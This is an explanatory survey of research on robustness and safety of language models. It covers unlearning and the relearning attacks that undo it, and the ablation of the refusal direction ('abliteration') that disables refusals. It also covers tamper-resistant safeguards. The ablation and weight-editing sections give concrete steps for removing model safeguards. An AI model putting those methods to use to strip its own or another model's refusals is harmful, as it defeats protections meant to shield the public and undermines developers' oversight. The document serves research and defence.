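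In smoothing, heavier noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture, so the classifier labels fewer unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, the classifier certified at a radius of 0.5 labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for the one certified at 3.0.

Proving robustness for ordinary networks can require giving up even more accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at a budget of 8/255, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within half a point, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

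Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply once attacks slightly exceeded the training budget. A different distance measure can also expose weaknesses. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attack to change a single color value by 127 steps, while the network may have been trained only against changes of 8 steps. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with several distance measures and reports worst-case failures that a test with one measure would miss.

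Adversarial training and smoothing also require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. Smoothing adds most of its computation at prediction time, since every prediction requires many runs of the network. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, yet making classifiers for them even moderately robust takes so much computation that, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, researchers have questioned whether adversarial training is practical for large language models.

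## Unlearning and relearning attacks on language models

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model. Unlike adversarial training, it would make even a successful jailbreak harmless if it worked, because the model would have nothing to reveal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this case in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Later studies recovered most of the supposedly removed knowledge, in one case by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples.

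Ideally, unlearning would produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the existing one on a forget set of text covering the knowledge to remove and a retain set of text covering knowledge to keep.

### Gradient ascent and representation misdirection

A language model learns a text x by changing its weights so that π(x), the probability it assigns to the text, goes up. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set, by minimizing

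L = E[ log π(x) ],

where E is the average over the forget set. Lowering the probability of a sentence from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers its term from −0.69 to −4.61. The loss has no minimum, and nothing in it protects the model's other knowledge. A variant called gradient difference therefore adds a second term:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain.

Both terms on the right are ordinary training losses, and α sets the weight of the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead uses a loss that levels off once the model assigns a text a much lower probability than the original model did.

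Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations. It picks a random direction u and a scale c, and pushes the activation h(t) of every token t in the forget set toward the same point:

L_forget = E[ Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ].

Suppose two tokens originally have the activations (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and c·u is (10, 0). Training moves both toward (10, 0), so the later layers can no longer tell them apart. On the retain set, a second loss keeps the activations close to their original values h₀:

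L_retain = E[ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ].

The method minimizes L_forget + α · L_retain. It computes this loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it. (One version of Li and colleagues' paper describes a closely related method called CUT, which replaces the random direction with one that leads from "expert" to "novice" activations.)

### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous information and removed anything they considered sensitive. The evaluator counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model gets a score even if it would normally refuse to answer. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

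According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. Researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check that a model has kept its general knowledge.

CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. The model's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it fell much more in the MMLU subjects closest to the removed topics.

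Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. They then used GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text that makes a model comply. It succeeded against the original version of a larger model in under 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version after 2,500. They concluded that the method did not merely hide the information. But they ran GCG on only two prompts, and they did not adapt either test to how the method works.

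A model can gain points on a multiple-choice benchmark without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A rise from 27% to 40% after an attack could therefore mean that the model has become better at guessing, though this trick alone can't explain a rise to 60%.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

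Suppose a model scores 65% on a test before unlearning, 27% afterward and 60% after an attacker retrains it. Retraining restored 33 of the 38 points that unlearning removed. If the attacker trained the model on the test answers, this shows only that the model can learn them again. If the training text did not contain the answers, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to meet the second condition. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, making sure that none directly answered a test question. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs and asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the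 answer choices. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the average rating rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to the level before unlearning.

These ratings measure how relevant a reply is to the question. Unlearned models often produced gibberish, so part of the increase may come from restored fluency instead of restored facts.

Two other experiments by Hu and colleagues avoid this problem because they look for a particular word or name. In one, they trained a model on material about Harry Potter, made it unlearn that material, and retrained it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". After retraining, the model could name Hermione Granger again. This attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but heavier unlearning made it less effective.

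The other experiment suggests that the attack works because unlearning makes words less likely but leaves the association between them in place. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists cut off after "Anthony". Although the retraining never used "Mark" as a target, "Mark" became more likely to follow "Anthony" again. After 17 steps of retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, but never if it had occurred only once.

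Recovery also depended on the retraining text. In a version of the experiment where text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair 100% of the time, a list of women's names did so 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences about the removed topics.

### Six attacks on RMU and NPO

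Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked RMU more thoroughly, with full access to the weights and activations. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more, one with NPO and one to refuse questions on the same topics. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scores 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
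|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Reading the answer from an inner layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

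Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, which have no overlap with the forget set, restored 31.7 of the 34.5 points that RMU had removed. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten examples of other material can't teach a model the answers to an additional 30% or more of the questions, so the model must have retained those answers after unlearning.

Removing a direction from each layer's activations worked even better against RMU, without changing any weights. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set material, then subtracted the part of each activation along this direction. RMU's change to the model was evidently simple enough to cancel this way.

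GCG had failed in the earlier tests partly because RMU fills the model's activations with noise when it detects a forbidden topic, and the standard version of GCG does not work against this noise. As with gradient masking in image classifiers, working inputs existed but the search did not find them. Łucki and colleagues changed the attack to look for a prefix that keeps the model from detecting the topic, and gave more weight to the early tokens. The prefix was optimized on only six questions and raised accuracy on the whole test to 53.9%.

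A model that scores high on multiple-choice questions is not always useful to an attacker. Some of the best prefixes restored most of the accuracy but left the model unable to hold a conversation. Others restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

NPO was harder to reverse than RMU in every attack except reading from an inner layer. Łucki and colleagues considered this a sign of deeper unlearning, but NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%.

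These white-box attacks refute the claim that RMU removes knowledge, because that claim is about the weights. They also matter for any open-weight model. They don't show that RMU fails in a product whose provider keeps the weights secret, since RMU's threat model allowed the attacker only black-box access.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A relearning attack is weaker evidence that a model retained the unlearned knowledge if the training text could have helped it answer the test questions. Hu and colleagues left out direct answers, but the background paragraphs they trained on may still contain clues. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled this out as far as possible by using facts independent of one another.

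The facts are divided at random into a set T for training and a set V for testing, and the developer applies unlearning to both. The attacker then retrains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. The year of one event in T can't reveal the year of an unrelated event in V, but retraining on T may undo whatever keeps the model from using its knowledge, which would make the facts in V available too. Any accuracy on V beyond what guessing would give must therefore come from knowledge that unlearning left in the weights.

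Deeb and Roger define removal with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer completely if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

A model that has completely unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 should have the same weights, apart from random variation in training, as it would if the true year were 1949. Nobody can calculate how much information about such facts remains in a large model's weights, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate. High accuracy proves that information remained, while accuracy near chance only suggests that it is gone.

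The tests used three datasets built from facts that models learn in their original training. The first contains events of the 20th century and their years, the second MMLU questions grouped into categories with little in common, and the third a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for measuring recovery, mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each adjusted so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

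In all of these tests, the retrained model was at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining. This ratio of accuracies differs from the share of lost points that returned. In the earlier example, if the original model still scored 65% after retraining, the ratio would be 60/65, or 92%, while 33 of the 38 lost points, or 87%, returned. A model that only guessed would have a ratio of 25/65, or 38%. Deeb and Roger's result therefore shows that most of the knowledge remained, but not that exactly 88% of it did.

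Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the dataset of years until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. The model had lost most of its useful knowledge, but retraining still restored much of what it was meant to forget.

Two checks support the method. In the first, the researchers invented names and birth years and retrained a model on some of them, though it had never seen any before. Its accuracy on the test set reached at most 31.2%, so learning some of the birthdays taught it little or nothing about the others. In the second, they hid knowledge in a model by training only the first half of its layers on the invented birthdays, then unlearning them by training only the second half, which left the facts in the first half untouched. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%.

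The invented birthdays also gave the one encouraging result for unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught a model these birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. After retraining, the ratio stayed below 35%, not far above guessing, for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but RMU's ratio was again high. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they know exactly what the model has learned, but such tests may make a method look more reliable than it is.

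The attack can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not bring back V. The attack also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because skills are hard to divide into independent parts.

A low score immediately after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that lowers WMDP accuracy further than RMU with slightly less damage to general knowledge, but that comparison alone can't show whether the knowledge would return.

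### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the need to remove knowledge from a model by keeping it out of the training data. Li and colleagues had judged this safeguard insufficient because users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger considered filtering the data and retraining impractical at the scale of modern models. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

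Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list based on the WMDP-Bio forget set. The stricter version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The other version does the same in that phase, but in the shorter final phase it passes flagged documents to a classifier, which keeps the ones it classifies as harmless. The classifier increased training computation by less than 1%, and neither version noticeably reduced the models' knowledge of unrelated subjects.

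Because of the longest-answer problem, O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version of the test without choices, comparing the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

The next test fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio forget set itself for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This is much harsher than the relearning attacks on RMU, because it teaches the missing material directly. The filtered models resisted it substantially better than models with other defenses, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, because they had never learned the material and so had no hidden knowledge to recover. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense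 that disrupts a trained model's activations on harmful topics.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passages. It is less clear how much supplying passages helps an attacker, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it.

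Changing the filtered models' activations directly also had some success as an attack, raising their scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the version without choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also tried adding false documents on the removed topics to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the scores.

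These are good results for models of this size, but even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 76.3% for the larger model that Li and colleagues tested. Filtering may work less well for more capable models. It also can't repair a model that has already been trained, whereas unlearning is meant to.

### Distillation and minor components

Distillation reuses an existing model. The developer applies unlearning to that model, then trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy its outputs. The unlearned model may still have the knowledge in its weights, but the new network doesn't inherit them. If the outputs don't reveal the knowledge, the new network has none for a relearning attack to recover. Training it takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning.

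In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues as a proof of concept for robustly suppressing knowledge through distillation on filtered data. Lee's study used models of up to 500 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, a twentieth as many. The results therefore provide little evidence of how robust distillation would be at a larger scale.

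Other researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used principal component analysis to see which parts of a model's activations change during unlearning. A few dominant components account for most of the variation between tokens. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Smaller changes in the many minor components were harder to reverse.

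From a simplified, linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derived that the share of the change reversed in component k after T steps of relearning is about

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant, unrelated to the scale in RMU. If c·T is 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change in a component with a variance of 1, but only 3% of the change in one with a variance of 0.01.

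Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components and the average direction from an activation before computing the unlearning loss. With RMU, the loss becomes

L = E[ Σₜ ‖P(h(t)) − c·u‖² ],

where P does the subtraction and c is again RMU's scale. This shifts more of the change into the minor components. MCU also works with MLP Breaking, an unlearning method that makes the outputs of certain layers as different as possible from the originals. Another technique, CIR, removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of the loss.

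Xiao and colleagues attacked each combination by retraining on some facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger had done. The table gives accuracy on the test facts before and after retraining.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
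| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 57.6% on WMDP-Cyber. With all three techniques combined, accuracy after retraining stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the MMLU score fell by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from CIR, an earlier method by other researchers. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after retraining by 29 points on WMDP-Bio and 19 on WMDP-Cyber, and then adding MCU lowered it by a further 3 and 6 points.

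Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which makes MCU look better than it is. On WMDP-Cyber, MCU reduced the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from higher accuracy before retraining.

The benefit also depends on how many components the developer subtracts. On WMDP-Bio, accuracy after retraining was 36.7% when two components were subtracted, which is worse than without MCU, while settings from 4 to 32 gave 24.2% to 26.4%. Subtracting components from the middle of the ranking, or random directions, helped much less than subtracting the dominant components, which supports the explanation behind the method.

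The team that proposed MCU reported all of these figures, and near-chance accuracy after this attack does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The team's formula implies that a longer attack would reverse more of the change in the minor components, although they argue that the training signal there is too inconsistent for an attacker to restore them reliably. They leave to future work the question of jailbreaks, which Łucki and colleagues had adapted to work against RMU.

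## Refusal training and the ablation of the refusal direction

Chat models with refusal training follow ordinary instructions but refuse almost every harmful request that a user makes openly. Unlike unlearning, this training is not meant to remove a model's knowledge. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, disabled refusal in 13 open-weight chat models by removing one direction from each model's internal activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

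### Finding the direction and removing it

Arditi and his co-authors ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The refusal direction r is this difference scaled to length 1. If the harmful average were (6, 3) and the harmless average (3, −1), the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so r would be (0.6, 0.8).

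Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along r:

h' = h − (h·r)r.

For h = (5, 0), the product h·r is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives h' = (3.2, −2.4). This has no component along r, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Arditi's team applied the formula to every token at every layer, so that the model could never represent the direction. To cause refusal, they added the difference between the averages to the activations at one layer.

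An attacker who has the weights can make the same change permanently. In the usual design of a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Suppose two layers add (2, 1) and (3, −1), for a total of (5, 0). Removing the component along r from each contribution gives (0.8, −0.6) and (2.4, −1.8), which add up to (3.2, −2.4), the same result as before. The contributions come from weight matrices, so the attacker can remove the component from the matrices themselves:

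W' = W − r(rᵀW).

If everything that adds to the total has been edited this way, the total never has a component along r. The edited model works with standard software and ordinary prompts. Users often call such models "abliterated".

### Results on 13 models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The main test used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful instructions. Unmodified models refused nearly all of them, while ablation sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers across the models. In a separate comparison of methods on Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because a model can answer without refusing and still say nothing harmful, as when one edited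 model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round.

Arditi and colleagues also tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful instructions. The attack success rates, shown in the table, depended on the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's request.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
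|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt contains an instruction to avoid harmful content, which the edited Llama 2 models still largely followed. The prompt's wording doesn't fully explain this, because the same prompt lowered the attack success rate on the edited Qwen 7B only from 79.2% to 75.5%. The prompt offers little protection, since anyone who can edit the weights can also leave it out.

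The edit did little damage to general ability. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Most other models changed just as little, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found less consistent results with publicly available software. Changes in GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81 points, depending on the model and the program.

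TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the exception in the original study. All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on it after the edit. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where refusing and correcting a false premise are closely related. When asked why the government hides the truth about alien spacecraft, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for the secrecy.

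### What ablation revealed about refusal training

Ablating the refusal direction showed that refusal in these models was a small, separable part of the computation, which an attacker could remove while leaving most other abilities intact. The ablation is a single change to the model that affects its response to harmful requests in general. A successful jailbreak, by contrast, shows that one input gets past the model's refusals, and the developer can add that input to the training data. Even a long list of such inputs leaves open whether they have a common cause or whether more training would eventually block them all.

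Refusal training also left the knowledge needed to answer in the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction made refusal less likely on open-ended WMDP questions but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice ones, so the direction affected whether the model answered but had little effect on its knowledge.

The refusal direction seems to exist before refusal training. Arditi's team looked at four base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse. The base models' activations already pointed along the corresponding chat model's refusal direction for harmful requests, and much less so for harmless ones. Fine-tuning apparently taught the models to refuse using a distinction they already represented, which may help explain why refusal is so easy to remove.

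The refusal direction also partly explained one kind of jailbreak. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and his co-authors studied a string of nonsense text that stopped the model from refusing when added to a harmful request. The string reduced the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request, but they attended to the string when it was present. The experiment covered only one string in one small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

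Fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmful examples could already remove refusals, and it did so slightly more completely than ablation in the comparison on Llama 3 8B. However, fine-tuning required harmful requests paired with harmful answers, whereas ablation needs only the requests. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computation. The study did not test proprietary models, and a user without access to the weights or activations cannot make the edit. Researchers have since tested ablation on models designed to resist tampering and proposed training models to withstand it.

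### One direction or several

The experiments show that removing one direction is enough to disable most refusals. They don't show whether removing a different direction would also work, or what this direction represents. Arditi and his co-authors described their result as an existence proof and said the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, kept the single direction but objected to setting its component to zero. A linear function of the activation is zero at the origin, whereas an affine function also has a constant term, so its zero point can be somewhere else. In the example above, the average harmless activation (3, −1) has a component of 1 along r. An activation with a component of 0 is therefore not typical of harmless requests. Marshall and his co-authors restore the harmless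 average after the projection:

h' = h − (h·r)r + (h₀·r)r,

where h₀ is the average activation on harmless requests. For h = (5, 0) this gives (3.8, −1.6), whose component along r is 1.

The correction is small here, but if the harmless average had a component of 50 along r, plain ablation would push every activation far from what the later layers normally receive. This appears to have happened in the recurrent network RWKV, which produced meaningless characters after plain ablation but coherent, compliant answers with the correction. The original formula worked on 13 models, presumably because their harmless averages were close enough to zero along r.

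Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that there is only one direction. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradients to search for directions that disable refusal when removed, cause it when added, and otherwise leave harmless answers unchanged. They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

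r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where the basis vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) is in the cone and (0.6, −0.8) is not. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Directions sampled from higher-dimensional cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

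Two directions at right angles may still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer but can affect it in later layers, which combine activations nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction at right angles to the original one, the original also weakened in later layers. They therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition. Each was less effective than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together worked better than removing the original direction alone.

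A search can find directions that disable refusal even if the model never normally uses them to refuse. To test for this, the team optimized text to suppress one of the independent directions. The resulting prompts jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, which shows that input text alone can affect the direction. However, all the searches used the same target answers, which the team had produced by ablating or adding the original direction, so the searches may have missed other mechanisms.

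Ablating the direction found by gradient search also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1% to 52.8% with the original kind of direction and to 56.7% with the new one. Part of the loss in earlier experiments therefore came from choosing the direction imprecisely.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that ask for something they cannot do, or that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

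Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and, at a similar rate, more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. The directions differed more when removed. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the models still declined about 30 to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly.

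Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, split the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B further, into one component for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The two are about 75 degrees apart, and their cosine similarities to the original kind of refusal direction are 0.68 and 0.24, respectively. Removing internal features associated with the first component reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features associated with the second reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests to 95%. Many of these lost refusals of questions about the model became evasive answers, so the model disclosed little more than before.

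These percentages are rough because the two researchers fitted each component on 10 prompts per category and tested removal on 10 to 20. They acknowledge that with so few prompts and 3,584 dimensions, some direction will always separate the categories perfectly. The better evidence is that removing each of the two sets of features had a different effect, while removing random features had none.

These studies do not refute the finding behind the original attack. Ablating one direction disables most refusals of harmful requests in the older chat models, but that direction is a poor description of everything that happens inside a model when it declines to answer.

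### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, present evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so ablating the refusal direction may not make a model mistake harmful requests for harmless ones. In three chat models, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the formatting that follows it. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The first position thus seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

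Zhao and colleagues also distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by adding each to the model's activations. They followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from the correct "no" to "yes", while adding the refusal direction left it at "no". If both directions represented harmfulness, both should have pushed the answer toward "yes".

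Base models fit this account less well. They don't refuse, yet their activations point along the refusal direction when a request is harmful. The direction may therefore mix a signal about harm with one about refusal, which is plausible because Arditi's team extracted it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

Zhao's team also found that some jailbreaks weakened the model's refusal signal without fully reversing its internal classification of the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed that classification either.

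The same separation appears when models can use software tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Harmfulness was easy to read from the activations in both settings, but with tools the models refused only when the harm signal was considerably stronger. Weaker ablation was also enough to disrupt refusal when the models used tools.

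### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or answering with its first word. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it can settle on refusing at any point in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five final answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more often than answers to the same prompt overall, so the decision to refuse depended partly on the chain of thought.

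In one model trained to reason by imitating a larger one, the first sentence could determine whether the model complied with a harmful request. For one such request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome developed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had explicitly trained to reason about safety rules.

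Ablation increased compliance with harmful requests in all four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of their original value, a much larger drop than in most of the 13 earlier models. This suggests that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in models that reason before answering. The evidence that the two are inseparable is weaker, because the team looked only for a single direction found by subtracting averages, and a more careful search in ordinary chat models had already found directions with fewer side effects.

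## Safeguards meant to survive changes to a model's weights

Anyone who holds an open-weight model can fine-tune it or remove its refusal direction. The developer cannot filter the model's inputs or monitor its users after release, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if it is impossible or much harder for an attacker who can change the weights to remove it. Several teams have claimed to have built such a safeguard, but later tests undid most of the protection, some by repeating the original attacks and others without fine-tuning.

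### Training against simulated tampering

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computation, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude jailbreaks, as well as attackers with a large share of the computation used to train the original model, since those attackers could train a model without safeguards.

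The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, this step pushes the model's activations toward random vectors, much as RMU does. The main training then minimizes

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. L_TR is low if the model is still safe after the attack. L_retain is the usual training loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the activations on that text.

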